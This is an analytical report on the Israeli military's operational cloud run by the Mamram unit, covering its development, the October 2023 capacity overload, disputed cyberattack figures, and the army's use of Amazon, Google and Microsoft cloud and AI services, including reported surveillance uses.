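# The Israeli military's operational cloud and Mamram, the unit that runs it

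## What Mamram is and how its operational cloud was built

The operational cloud of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) is a pool of computing power, storage and software that the military keeps in its own data centres for use in combat. Officers at headquarters and in the field use it to open maps, watch drone video and work on targets. Mamram, the IDF's Center of Computing and Information Systems, hosts the cloud and also runs the military's central servers and networks.

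The cloud came to wide public attention in the summer of 2024. On 10 July, Mamram's commander, Col. Racheli Dembinsky, spoke to about a hundred people from the military and industry at IT for IDF, an annual Israeli trade conference on military computing. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call obtained a recording. Dembinsky confirmed publicly for the first time that the army was using cloud services from civilian technology companies, as Responsible Statecraft reported in *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*. The army had already built a cloud of its own, and most of the evidence about it comes from the officers who built it.

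### Mamram and the units around it

The IDF founded Mamram in 1959 around its first computer, an American-made Philco, which the unit at first ran for any other unit that needed it. In *Human Resources, Not Cyber Attacks, Are the Israeli Military’s Biggest Challenge*, Keren Tsuriel Harari (2019) interviews Mamram's commander, whom the army allowed the press to identify only as "Colonel O". The commander said Mamram now built the computing infrastructure for all military operations, wrote applications for the different services and defended many of the networks.

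Mamram turned towards combat late in that history. Col. Hanan Iserovich, an earlier commander, dated the change to 2010 when speaking to Yaakov Lappin in 2015 for *Even if a missile strikes our operations*. Until then, most of the IDF's computer systems had dealt with personnel and logistics. The army then saw from small civilian devices with maps, GPS and live video what it could give its soldiers. Iserovich gave the example of a battalion commander and a helicopter pilot who need to agree on a building. They see it from different angles, and agreeing over the radio could take 15 minutes. On Mamram's network, the commander pressed on the building in an image, and the pilot received a mathematical tag that marked the same spot. Mamram was therefore doing much of what officers later called the cloud's work before the cloud existed. By 2015 it was handling hundreds of live video channels at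 a time and kept backup servers underground in case a missile hit its main site.

Mamram belongs to the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, the General Staff branch responsible for military communications, computing and cyber defence. The directorate dates from 2003 and took its present name in May 2017, according to Daniel Rosenne (2026), in *IDF Signal Corps: Iron Swords (2023-2025)*. The book is an unofficial history of the corps in the war that began in October 2023. It was published by the association that commemorates the corps' fallen soldiers, and a notice in it says that neither the defence establishment nor the state endorses it. It is sympathetic to the corps, so it is more reliable on dates and structure than on how well the systems worked. In 2024, Mamram was under Lotem, the directorate's technology formation. Emanuel Fabian described the later reorganisation in *Focusing on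 AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate*.

Matzpen, another unit in the directorate, is easy to confuse with Mamram. Broadly, Matzpen develops operational software, including applications for the internal cloud, and Mamram supplies the machines and services that the software runs on. The division is not strict, since Iserovich said that Mamram had application writers of its own.

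Unit 8200 is the signals-intelligence and cyber unit of Military Intelligence, a different branch from Mamram's. Tzachi Davidi's *Civilian Disruption, Military Intelligence* treats the unit's development as part of that directorate's history. Col. Shai, then head of the air force's computing department, wrote in *The Information Revolution in the IDF* (about 2017) that Military Intelligence, the air force, the navy and the ground forces had their own software houses. A report about data that Unit 8200 holds is therefore not, by itself, evidence about Mamram's cloud.

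### How a private cloud works

An army with a separate network for each service has trouble sharing spare computing capacity. Suppose three services each buy ten servers for their own application, and each application normally uses a fifth of its servers' capacity. Thirty servers are then doing the work of six. But if the ground forces' application suddenly needs twelve servers, it cannot borrow the air force's idle ones, because they are on a different network and run different software.

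A private cloud removes the walls between the machines in several steps:

1. Engineers link the physical servers, in one data centre or several, and put them under common management software.
2. On each server a program called a hypervisor divides the processor time and memory into virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system.
3. When a development team asks for computing power, the management software finds a server with room and creates a virtual machine there. Nobody has to buy or install anything.
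4. Many applications now share the same hardware while the software keeps their data apart. An application under heavy load can receive more virtual machines and give them back afterwards.
5. The operator provides common services such as login, maps and databases once, and every application draws on them.

In the example, a pool of thirty servers can easily give the ground forces their twelve. But if all three services need twelve at once, the pool is six servers short. The owner of a private cloud can share out only the hardware it has bought, and must order and install more to expand the pool. Mamram ran into this limit in October 2023.

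A public cloud uses the same technique on a far larger scale. A company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft owns the data centres and rents capacity to many customers, whose peaks mostly fall at different times, so any one customer can usually get more capacity within minutes. One drawback is that the customer's data and programs sit on the company's machines. An army that keeps its cloud on-premises, meaning on servers it owns and houses itself, gives up this ability to expand quickly in return for control, and can cut the whole system off from the internet.

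A unit in the field may also lose its connection to the data centre, so the IDF planned smaller copies of the cloud. Omer Dagan and Lior Bar-Lev (2020), in *On the Way to Digital Superiority, a Stop at Delphi*, described a "cloudlet" for a division or brigade and a "nano-cloudlet" for a battalion, both designed to keep working when cut off behind enemy lines.

*Edge computing flexibility enables critical defense and security advantages*, an undated customer story by Red Hat, an American software company and a supplier to Mamram, gives some detail on how Mamram built the cloudlets. It says virtual machines took up too many resources on small field installations, so Mamram adopted Red Hat's OpenShift platform, which runs applications in containers. A container packages a program with what it needs but shares the operating system beneath it, so it uses fewer resources than a virtual machine.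 Red Hat says the time needed to set up infrastructure services at a field site fell from weeks to between three and six hours, but this is a marketing figure. The story's description of a central cloud, with core data centres across the country and extensions at the edge, is more useful because it comes from outside the army and matches what the officers said.

### From separate networks to a shared cloud

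The army tried to join its computer systems long before there was talk of a cloud. Omer Dagan and Bar-Lev, who were part of the effort, recount that the directorate's founders wanted one computing policy for the whole IDF in 2003. The services, especially the air force, resisted, citing their independence. The programme shrank to the ground forces and the General Staff, while each service kept building what Omer Dagan and Bar-Lev call a computing island. Even when connected, the systems on these islands could not exchange data because their designs differed. A new programme, "Networked IDF", began in 2014. According to Col. Shai, it was the first to combine the services' work on computing infrastructure.

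By 2018 Mamram's goal had become a single cloud for the whole IDF. Col. Talya Gazit, then its commander, told a conference for people working in the security sector that the IDF would stop connecting its various units and instead "create one technological space for the entire IDF". *Mamram Commander* (2018), in The Jerusalem Post, reported that Mamram had previously created a specific network for each unit and now meant to fuse them into one hybrid cloud. The article paraphrased Gazit as saying that within two or three years the army would have an operational cloud that collected all information and passed it on in real time. So much data would require artificial intelligence to process it, according to the same paraphrase, but AI would only aid human decision-makers.

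Only a year later, Colonel O was speaking of the "operations cloud" as something that existed. He told Tsuriel Harari that developing a military application used to take months, but developers could now design, build and test one in weeks. He was also trying to attract recruits whom technology companies wanted, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic. Lt. Col. Lior Levy was less positive in *The IDF's Readiness for Digital Transformation*, an article in the army's journal *Maarachot*. Writing after a new Digital Transformation directorate began work in September 2019, he described the cloud platform as still being set up. He complained that the services were building sophisticated systems without common standards, at great expense and for little return. Most likely, some applications were running on a shared cloud by 2019 but much of the army had yet to join it.

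The transformation directorate was supposed to bring the rest in. It worked within the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate as part of the IDF's multi-year plan for 2020–2024, and Rosenne credits it with leading the move from data centres to public, security and military clouds. He does not define these terms, but presumably "public" means commercial, "security" means shared across the defence establishment, and "military" means the army's own.

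Meanwhile, engineers at Lotem were working towards what Omer Dagan and Bar-Lev called an "IDF Amazon". Until then, each project had designed its entire system itself and then sought the planners' approval. Now the army would first set up common network, cloud and data layers, and each project would have to build on them. Maj. Gen. Lior Carmeli, as head of the C4I directorate, had likewise written in his preface to a military journal's issue on digital warfare that every weapon the IDF developed must fit a shared digital architecture.

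By this time, officers were looking beyond their own servers. Col. Eli Birenbaum, who headed the transformation directorate's architecture department, said in JNS's *IDF is undergoing a digital transformation* that the IDF's infrastructure would always be smaller than Amazon's or Google's, and that the army was seeking a large international company to help build a bigger military cloud. The programme of the fifth IT for IDF conference, held on 12 July 2021, was titled "Now Cloudy: The Journey in Pursuit of the Cloud". The theme is evidence of what the army and its suppliers wanted to discuss, but not of how much they had finished. Few people describe this cloud in public, and some have several ties to it. For example, the chairman of the conference's content committee was a reserve officer who worked for a computing contractor and was also a director of the association that later published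 Rosenne's book.

In March 2022, before the war, another Mamram commander, "Col. Y", described the arrangement in JNS's *IDF colonel*, an interview that The Algemeiner reprinted on 28 March. According to the interview, the unit developed its cloud platforms in its own data centres, and they processed data both at the core of the military's networks and at the edge, where field units operate. Mamram had also begun to adopt commercial cloud systems alongside its own, which Col. Y called a hybrid system. She said users did not need to know which kind of cloud they were using so long as it was secure.

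Gazit's timetable was therefore reasonably accurate, at least if judged by whether the army had a working cloud, not whether that cloud carried all of its information. None of these officers said how many servers Mamram had or how much load they could handle.

### The data lake and why it matters for AI

Applications that run on the same servers do not automatically share data, so the second half of the project was to bring their records together. Its main public advocate was Brig. Gen. Aviad Dagan (no relation to Omer Dagan is on record), who headed the transformation directorate. He then took command of the whole C4I directorate in October 2024, as Fabian reported in *Maj. Gen. Aviad Dagan takes over IDF Computer Service Directorate* (2024).

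Aviad Dagan described a "data lake" fed and processed by "data factories". A data lake is usually a store that takes in data from many sources in whatever form it arrives, so that programs can later use it for purposes nobody had in mind when collecting it. Rosenne quotes Dagan as saying that the factories form the lake's infrastructure. The army built them by service, by geographic sector and by type of mission, and connected them all so that information or a conclusion drawn in one can reach users everywhere. Dagan called building the lake "no less than a miracle", because it meant breaking down the walls between sea, air and land.

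Rosenne places this work in the years before the war, but his quotations come from a trade-press article of May 2024, seven months after the war began. They are weak evidence for how complete the lake was in October 2023. An interview from April 2023 is better evidence. Lt. Col. Mark Mendelman, a research and development officer in the directorate, told Joe Charlaff in *A digital revolution* that his command-and-control system was built around a private cloud and already had "at least 95%" of the information. He used the word "lake" differently, to mean a separate database for each area of operations, though all commanders could open all the lakes. His system mainly served units on routine border security, so the percentage does not describe the IDF as a whole.

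Pooling data lets AI find patterns across records that were kept in separate databases. In a made-up example, a radar records a vehicle, a patrol reports a closed road and a camera films a warehouse. Each record is unremarkable alone, but software that can match all three by time and place may find that the same three events occurred together on the same night in each of the past four months. Col. Shai argued more generally that once separate layers of information are pooled, cross-checking them exposes connections, patterns and anomalies that a person could not find in the time available. Mendelman said people can take in the data of an hour or a day, perhaps a week, but not a year of movements in one region with the weather taken into account.

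Machine-learning systems also need many past examples to learn from, and a developer who must negotiate with five services for access will have fewer of them. Omer Dagan and Bar-Lev therefore list as a design principle that every database should be open to the relevant analysts across the IDF for AI development, subject to secrecy compartments and individual permissions.

Pooling data creates a need for AI as well as an opportunity to use it. Col. Shai reported that when the new sensors and joined databases filled up, information systems collapsed and the people processing the material could no longer do their jobs properly. The solution was to automate the processing.

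The officers did not quite agree on how far the automation should go. Gazit had limited AI to aiding human decisions. Aviad Dagan likewise said that people would still make the decisions, only faster and more accurately, but he added that the connected factories made it possible to rank targets and choose which force would strike them. Birenbaum went further, telling JNS that small processing units at the front would gather data from sensors and then "make recommendations or activate firepower, using the central cloud". He was describing a plan, and one remark in an interview is not enough to show that the IDF ever built such a system. The obstacle he expected was that a battalion commander would first have to understand why he should trust a machine's instruction to go right or left.

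## The overload of October 2023

Dembinsky gave the army's first public figure for the operational cloud's capacity in her lecture at IT for IDF on 10 July 2024, nine months after the war began. Nearly everything known about the overload comes from that lecture.

### The lecture and its reporters

The conference took place in Rishon Lezion, near Tel Aviv. Google's logo briefly appeared on the list of sponsors before it disappeared. Dembinsky said that help from the companies in her audience and from the reservists had been a "force multiplier" for her unit. Because she was speaking to suppliers, she had some reason to say that their help had brought the crisis to a good end. Her admission that Mamram had run short of computing power is easier to believe because it did not flatter the unit.

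The first press reports led with Dembinsky's count of attempted cyberattacks. Yaron (2024), in *IDF Computer Systems Targeted by Billions of Cyberattacks during War*, written for Haaretz two days after the lecture, covered the overload only after that count, and English-language outlets chose the same headline. Abraham (2024), in *‘Order from Amazon’*, published on 4 August and republished by Responsible Statecraft, drew on a recording of the lecture obtained by +972 Magazine and Local Call. It concentrated on the commercial cloud companies and gave details of the overload that the earlier reports lacked. All these articles rest on one speech. Where they agree, the reporters probably heard her correctly, but their agreement is no evidence that her figures were right.

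### From emergency mode to the peak of 27 October

All Israel News' *IDF has fended off more than three billion cyberattacks since Oct 7* reports that Dembinsky received a phone call on the morning of 7 October and assumed that the alert system had malfunctioned. She soon realized that Israel was under a broad attack, put on her uniform and drove to the base, where Mamram began moving to emergency mode. It had to keep people and systems working without interruption.

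Troops near Gaza lost much of their communications that day for a different reason. According to Rosenne, Hamas had hit most of the unmanned communications sites on the Gaza Division's front line. Rosenne quotes a brigade commander, Col. Uri Levin, on running the fighting from private mobile phones. Mamram's shortage developed later, as the army took in more people who needed the unit's systems.

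According to Rosenne, the army called up 300,000 reservists within 48 hours. He also quotes Brig. Gen. Yael Grossman, who commanded Lotem in 2024, as saying that "the organisation" tripled in size within days. She probably meant the army as a whole, since she was talking about the mass call-up. Dembinsky said the reservists and the growth in users caused several peaks. She described one as "reasonable" and said another, on 27 October, brought "an extraordinary amount of users". She called that day the eve of the ground incursion into Gaza, while Rosenne says the ground operation began that day.

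A shared cloud with a fixed pool of servers runs short when all its users are busy at once, as they are during an invasion. Dembinsky did not say how many users Mamram had on 27 October or on a normal day.

Rosenne describes similar worries about another system, Tzayad (the "Digital Ground Army"), which ground units use for command and control. The army had never run it in every manoeuvring unit at once. One night shortly before the invasion, the chief of staff called an urgent meeting about its readiness and asked the chief signal officer, Brig. Gen. Yossi Karadi, whether it would work. Karadi told him to go ahead. The system worked, but handling the traffic took a long effort, and engineers had to correct it during the fighting. This gives some independent support to Dembinsky's general point that the invasion put far more demand on the army's computers than they were used to, though it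 does not confirm her figures, since Tzayad is not Mamram's cloud.

### What "120% capacity" means

According to the paraphrase closest to her quoted words, Dembinsky said Mamram reached a point at which it "was allocating computing resources at 120% capacity". An operator can allocate more than 100% of its capacity by promising users more computing resources than it has, a practice known as over-allocation or overcommitment.

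Suppose a cloud has 1,000 processor cores and its operator has promised 1,200 to applications. On a quiet day the applications use half of what they were promised, or 600 cores, and the shortage goes unnoticed. If they all ask for their full share at once, the operator has only 1,000 cores to divide, so each application gets five-sixths of what it was promised. An application that was promised 12 cores gets 10, and a calculation that should take ten minutes takes twelve.

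If demand stays above capacity, the delay grows. Each minute, 1,200 core-minutes of new work arrive and the machines complete 1,000. After an hour the backlog is 12,000 core-minutes, which would take the entire cloud twelve minutes to clear even if no new work arrived. Users whose maps have frozen may also reload them, adding to the queue. Memory is harder to share than processor time, because a program that cannot get the memory it needs may stop altogether.

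The 120% allocation was serious in October because users were active. Operators routinely over-allocate, and the same figure would not be alarming on a day when most users were idle. Dembinsky spoke of "overloads and slowdowns" and said the situation would have overwhelmed her unit if it had not dealt with them.

She did not say whether the percentage referred to processors, memory or storage, and it is unclear what she counted as full capacity. If she meant all of Mamram's hardware, the cloud was in the situation described in the example, but if she meant a planning limit that kept some machines in reserve, there may still have been room. The 120% figure has no second source, since Dark Reading's *IDF has rebuffed 3 billion cyberattacks since Oct. 7, colonel claims* takes it from the same lecture.

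It is also uncertain how much the soldiers noticed. Abraham reports technical problems that threatened to slow military functions, but does not name any application that failed. According to Yaron, Dembinsky said the army's systems had never gone out of service, but she was talking about the effects of cyberattacks, so her statement does not rule out a failure caused by too many users.

During Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025, a fault affected some of the army's systems that depended on Mamram's storage. Rosenne quotes a lieutenant on the cloud's network team, who said they worked for two days straight to find and correct the errors but gave no further details. A fault in one of the army's old separate networks would have been less likely to spread to the others.

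### Rationing, spare servers and another data centre

Mamram first rationed its existing capacity and added servers. Dembinsky described the rationing as "regulating computing and storage resources". In a shared cloud, this usually means lowering the limits on less urgent work to free capacity for more important work. For example, a team testing new software might lose half its virtual machines so that a division's maps keep loading. Dembinsky did not say which users lost capacity or who decided.

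The new servers went into the existing data centres. Citing the recording, Abraham also reports that Mamram activated all the spare servers in the army's warehouses. The army already owned these servers, so it did not have to wait for a delivery. In the illustrative cloud above, another 200 cores would be enough to supply everything that was promised. But a real data centre also needs floor space, electricity and cooling for each server, and the number of users in October was still rising.

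"This wasn't enough," Dembinsky said, so Mamram set up an additional data centre to support operational systems. She gave no location, size or opening date. Companies usually need a year or more to build a large data centre, so if the army opened this one within weeks or a few months, it most likely fitted out a building it already had.

The accounts differ on whether the new centre solved the problem. All Israel News ends its quotation with the centre, which could easily suggest that it did. In Abraham's account, the spare servers and the centre together were still not enough, and Mamram turned to commercial clouds. Yaron also mentions greater use of those clouds, which makes Abraham's account more likely.

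Rosenne may be describing the same construction work. He writes that the army set up new computing centres in an "unprecedented and creative" way, using solutions from Matzov, its centre for ciphers and information security. Matzov's involvement is plausible, because a new site that handles secret data needs encrypted links before it can join the rest of the network. But Rosenne writes of centres in the plural, gives no date, and mentions neither the overload nor Mamram in that passage. His footnote cites sponsored content about Matzov that the business newspaper TheMarker ran in June 2025. His account is therefore only weak evidence that the army built computing centres during the war, and it does not show that one of them was Dembinsky's.

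The overload seems to have influenced how the army later described the cloud's purpose. Before the war, the officers who promoted the cloud had talked mainly about speed and shared data. In January 2026 Grossman wrote, as quoted by Rosenne, that it lets headquarters, services and field units stay connected even under load, damage or disconnection. But she was describing an aim, and neither she nor Dembinsky published a test of how many users the enlarged cloud could serve.

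### The intelligence system that crashed

Dembinsky's figure often appears alongside a more dramatic one about a different system. An anonymous security source told +972 and Local Call that at the start of the war the army considered moving an intelligence system used for many of the attacks in Gaza to public cloud servers. Responsible Statecraft quoted the source as saying, "There were 30 times more users, so it just crashed."

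The source did not name the system, say when it crashed or for how long, or say that it ran on Mamram's cloud. Military Intelligence has its own software houses and servers, so the system may well have run elsewhere. The source also did not say that the army went through with the move.

The two figures cannot be combined. The thirtyfold increase in users is relative to the system's own peacetime use, which may have been small. If, hypothetically, 200 analysts normally used it, 6,000 people would produce the increase, and they could crash a system built for a few hundred while adding little to the load on a cloud that served the whole army. Dembinsky's 120% compares promised capacity with actual hardware and does not count users. The thirtyfold figure is therefore not evidence that Mamram's cloud had thirty times its usual users, or that it crashed. No second source confirms the increase.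 However, the source was not repeating the lecture, and if the account is accurate, at least one other part of the army also had too little computing capacity for the war.

### Three billion cyberattacks

In a statement that made headlines in July, Dembinsky said that the army had faced more than three billion cyberattacks since 7 October and had stopped them all, with no damage to any computer system. The targets included the operational cloud.

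Three billion attacks in the 277 days between 7 October and the lecture is nearly 11 million a day, or about 125 every second. People cannot carry out attacks at that rate, so the vast majority of the events counted must have been automated. Most were probably probes, in which a program tries to connect to a computer to see whether it responds, and a firewall blocks and records the attempt.

Such records accumulate quickly. An internet address has 65,536 numbered ports on which a computer can accept connections, and a scanning program may try every one. If the firewall logs each try as an attack, 165 full scans of a single address each day would produce three billion records by July. A flood of traffic meant to make a website unreachable, at a million requests a second, would reach the same total in 50 minutes.

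The Record's *Attacks on Israeli orgs 'more than doubled' since October 7* notes that Dembinsky did not break the attacks down by type, say how sophisticated they were, or attribute them to anyone. Gil Messing, chief of staff at the Israeli security company Check Point, told The Record that his company had no data on attacks against the military cloud, but that the total probably included incidents of "any sort".

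It is also unclear how many of the attempts targeted the cloud. The Record describes all three billion as attacks on the army's cloud network, whereas Yaron refers to IDF computer systems in general. Yaron's description is more plausible because Mamram also runs the army's public websites, according to Dark Reading, and anyone on the internet can probe those. The classified networks are supposed to be closed to the outside, so an ordinary scan should never reach them.

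Other Israeli counts are far smaller because they measure different things. Check Point put the average Israeli organisation at more than 2,200 attacks a week. The army's total is about 76 million a week, some 34,000 times as many. The army is a much bigger target, but a gap that wide suggests it also used a looser definition of an attack. The Media Line's *Cyber Sector Takes Center Stage* reports that the National Cyber Directorate, the civilian agency for cyber defence, had recorded 2.5 times more incidents since the war began, of which 800 had significant potential for damage. Rosenne records that in December 2025 Aviad Dagan, by then head of the C4I directorate, told an army publication that the directorate had blocked enemy attempts to disable national systems "dozens" of times in two years. That is probably closer to the number of attacks that worried the army's own defenders.

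Hostile activity almost certainly increased. Israel's State Comptroller reported in June 2026 that attacks on civilian organizations had grown in scope and strength during the war. But that finding concerns civilian targets, and no outside body has confirmed the figure of three billion.

Dembinsky's other claim, that the army stopped every attack, is harder to test because defenders can count only the attacks they detect. Rosenne also mentions that during the ground operation Hamas captured and broke into some of the army's digital map devices, which were converted civilian smartphones. The army therefore did not connect the devices to Tzayad. Hamas had physical possession of the phones, so this was not a failure of Mamram's network defences, but it does mean that "no damage to any computer system" cannot cover everything the army used.

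Dembinsky attributed the slowdowns of October 2023 to the army's own users rather than to cyberattacks. No public evidence shows that a cyberattack took the operational cloud out of service.

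## The turn to Amazon, Google and Microsoft

When the spare servers and the additional data centre were not enough, Mamram decided to "go outside, to the civilian world", Dembinsky said in her lecture. According to Responsible Statecraft, she said the big technology companies let the army buy unlimited storage and processing at the click of a button, without housing the machines. She said the "most important" advantage was their artificial intelligence: "We've already reached a point where our systems really need it." Her slides twice showed the logos of the companies' cloud businesses, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. She did not say which services the army had bought or how it used them.

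She also spoke of "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, but the two main accounts differ on what she credited for it. +972 and Local Call report that she credited working with the companies. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that she credited AI. The +972 reporters had the recording, so their version is probably closer to her words. The difference matters because the companies also sold the army ordinary storage and processing, which may have helped it as much as AI did. Neither account quotes her whole sentence or measures the effect.

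### What left the internal cloud

Mamram hosted the operational cloud on internal military servers, not on the three companies' servers. Dembinsky began by explaining this, and she called the internal cloud a "weapons platform". The commercial services supplemented it.

The army told +972 and Local Call that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from the internal cloud to the companies' public clouds. But three intelligence sources told the reporters that AWS supplied Military Intelligence with a server farm for material from the mass surveillance of Gaza's population. Military Intelligence had used the system since at least the end of 2022, before the overload. The sources said the army's own servers could not hold billions of audio files. One source described working with two screens, one for the army's private systems and the other for AWS, and placing "orders from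 Amazon" for information.

Most intelligence on Palestinian operatives stayed on the army's internal computers, and defence sources called the operational use of the Amazon material "negligible" by comparison. But three people who took part in attacks said the material had given them "supplementary information" before a number of air strikes, some of which killed many civilians. Another source had used it to find out who was in a crowded building where a senior Hamas member was hiding, before a planned attack that the army called off.

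The army's statement and the sources' accounts can both be true, because the statement was about material on the internal cloud and the intercepted calls may never have been there. ynet reported in November 2026 that Military Intelligence has its own central data centre, which a technology unit called Sapir maintains and which also serves Unit 8200. People in the security services also disagree about what counts as sensitive. Some told +972 that raw material about a whole population becomes sensitive only when somebody turns it into a target. Anatoly Kushnir co-founded Comm-IT, an Israeli company that helps military units move to commercial clouds. He said "the operational side is definitely not there", but added that "there are intelligence things that are partially kept there". The second remark is more credible because he sells such moves and had reason to be reassuring.

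The army's denial is much weaker if it means that nothing sensitive went to the companies at all. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarised a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. According to the investigation, an IDF department known as Rolling Stone sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv early in the war because it wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, for facial recognition. The documents and sources also indicated that sensitive intelligence was transferred. The IDF told the newspaper that it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs. Documents are better evidence than anonymous interviews alone, but the two investigations are not fully independent because Yuval Abraham worked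 on both.

### Nimbus

The army buys much of its commercial computing through Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract that Israel signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. The Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* lists the Defence Ministry and the IDF among the bodies that collaborate on the project. Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* reported that the project covered the IDF as well as the ministries, and that Microsoft had lost the tender. Google nevertheless "routinely downplays the military elements", according to The Intercept (2024). The Intercept also found a procurement document that required two state-owned weapons manufacturers to use Amazon and Google for cloud computing.

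Under Nimbus, the servers are in Israel but belong to the companies. Google opened its Israeli data centres in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. Kotliar and Gekker, in *Migrating the state into corporate clouds*, put the total at six large sites, some newly built and some converted. The location matters legally because a court can more easily order a company to hand over data stored in the court's own country. Kushnir said that with sites in Israel, even sensitive security bodies could turn to the cloud more readily in wartime, since they had less to fear from foreign courts.

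American companies can still receive orders from American courts, and the contract reportedly provides for that. In late 2025 the Jerusalem Post described leaked documents that set out a payment code. Under it, if a foreign government obtains Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel, the company pays Israel a sum that identifies the country by its telephone code. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. If the company cannot lawfully reveal even the country, it pays 100,000 shekels. Amazon and Google denied that they were circumventing the law, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that collects such reports and companies' replies. Israel's Finance Ministry called the allegation of illegality "false, irresponsible, and baseless".

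Dembinsky valued the AI services most, but The Jerusalem Post also noted that most of the AI processing still took place abroad, even though Nimbus data stay in Israel.

The Defence Ministry has also tried to protect data on rented machines by technical means. It selected Anjuna Confidential Cloud for its entry into the public cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry chooses Anjuna Security to secure sensitive data*. Such software generally keeps data encrypted in a server's memory even while a program is working on it, so the cloud company's staff cannot read it.

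### Disconnected AI and Sirius

Some military systems are not allowed to connect to the internet. For those, the supplier can pack a trained AI model into a container that the army installs on its own closed network, so recordings and pictures never leave the building. Microsoft advertises "disconnected containers" of this kind for transcription, translation and the analysis of documents and images.

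In 2022, before the war, Itai Binyamin, an AI expert who then worked with Azure, told graduates of Mamram that they could run Microsoft's AI "even on-prem, on your servers", without an internet connection. He showed them Microsoft's facial recognition tool identifying the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a news video. The army's internal systems could use commercial AI in this way without sending out any classified data, which would fit both Dembinsky's enthusiasm and the army's denial. However, a demonstration to former members does not show that Mamram installed the product.

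The method has drawbacks. Col. Assaf Navot, a former senior army computing officer who now heads Comm-IT's defence division, said the challenge was to bring in the "brain" of the civilian clouds "without it living outside". He admitted that the army could not reproduce everything the companies' own clouds do. A disconnected model also has to run on hardware the army already owns, so it does not relieve a shortage of servers.

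Col. Avi Dadon, who headed the Defence Ministry's purchasing administration until 2023, described the planned Project Sirius to +972 as a "private and air-gapped security cloud" for the IDF and the ministry alone. Three security sources said it would be built on the cloud companies' infrastructure and that Israel's security agencies would use it for classified systems. Unlike Nimbus's public cloud, it would not be connected to the internet. It would also rely more on the companies than Mamram's present cloud, which the army largely built itself.

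Dadon said discussions about such a cloud had gone on for more than a decade. In May 2024 the military advertised for an expert to move some systems to Nimbus and to "prepare the upload of core, operational systems" to the security cloud. As of that August, no company had signed a contract for Sirius. In 2026 there is still no public sign of a signed contract or a working system. Secrecy could be the reason, but given the project's history, delay is at least as likely.

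### Speed, secrecy and surveillance

Supporters of commercial cloud in the army mostly argued that it would save time. Kushnir said that when the army relied on systems it had developed itself, it could wait months or years for a new service. A security source said the army could also add servers as it needed them, perhaps renting ten for a thousand dollars a month in peacetime and spending a million dollars on a thousand more in a war. These figures were illustrations, not quoted prices. The argument for using the companies' AI was similar. An intelligence source recalled superiors pointing out that the companies already had good speech-to-text software and asking, "Why develop everything in the army unit if the capabilities already exist?"

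Dadon also argued that an army with limited storage must keep deleting what seems unimportant, and may later need the deleted material to locate someone. Dembinsky said the army had been saving all its combat material since October 2023. But Dadon saw that this would be hard to undo, because an organisation that has stored far more than its own servers can hold would have to delete most of it to return to them. He compared uploading to the cloud to "handing over the keys of a Mercedes to someone else", and said "I don't know" when asked, in effect, how to use the car safely.

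Others in the army worried about the data itself. One source found it "scary" to surrender intimate information about Palestinians to private companies "that have the goal of making money". An intelligence source who asked about the security risk was told it was "dwarfed by the value of using it". That may be right for storage of little operational value, but the army has not published its judgement of the risks and benefits.

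Human rights groups object to the companies supplying these services, however well the data is guarded. Nadim Nashif, who directs 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, asked the companies to "make sure that their products are not used to harm people". Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said neither Nimbus supplier had disclosed what human rights checks, if any, it made before joining. Fatafta (2025), in *AI for War*, calls the companies' systems "integral to Israel’s genocidal campaign".

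Google responded that it was committed to AI "that protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security", Mednick and colleagues reported. In February 2025 it had removed from its public policy a promise not to use its AI for weapons and surveillance. OpenAI, whose models the army bought through Azure, said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. AWS told the Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and would not discuss customers without their consent.

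Amazon's reply comes close to conceding a point its critics make. Gabriel Schubiner, a former Google employee who campaigns against the contracts, dismissed the companies' ethical principles as public relations with "no real effect". He also said the companies cannot tell in real time what customers do with their services. If so, a rule against surveillance is hard to enforce, though Microsoft's conduct in 2025 suggests that a supplier can find out a good deal when it investigates.

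### How much the army used Microsoft

The best public figures on the army's commercial cloud concern Microsoft, the company that lost the Nimbus tender. Mednick and colleagues reviewed internal company information and published their findings in February 2025:

- The army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024. The comparison is with the week before 7 October.
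- The data that it stored on Microsoft servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.
- Its use of Microsoft's computer servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

Microsoft declined to comment, and the army declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI.

The first figure is the most famous but the least informative, because it has no baseline. If the army had transcribed ten hours of audio in the week before the war, transcribing 2,000 hours in a later week would account for a 200-fold rise. The figure was also a peak, not an average. The storage figure is a better guide to scale, although the article leaves it unclear whether the doubling began in October 2023 or March 2024. All three figures cover the whole Israeli military and do not separate Mamram from Unit 8200, so they cannot show how much extra capacity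 Mamram rented after the overload.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation with +972 and Local Call into Unit 8200's use of Azure. According to Amnesty International's summary, the central finding was that the unit used Azure to collect, store, replay and analyse millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's Defence Ministry. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* did not present this as a break with Israel, and Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with other products, including some for military purposes.

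The unit was 8200, not Mamram, and the calls were in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, not on the operational cloud.

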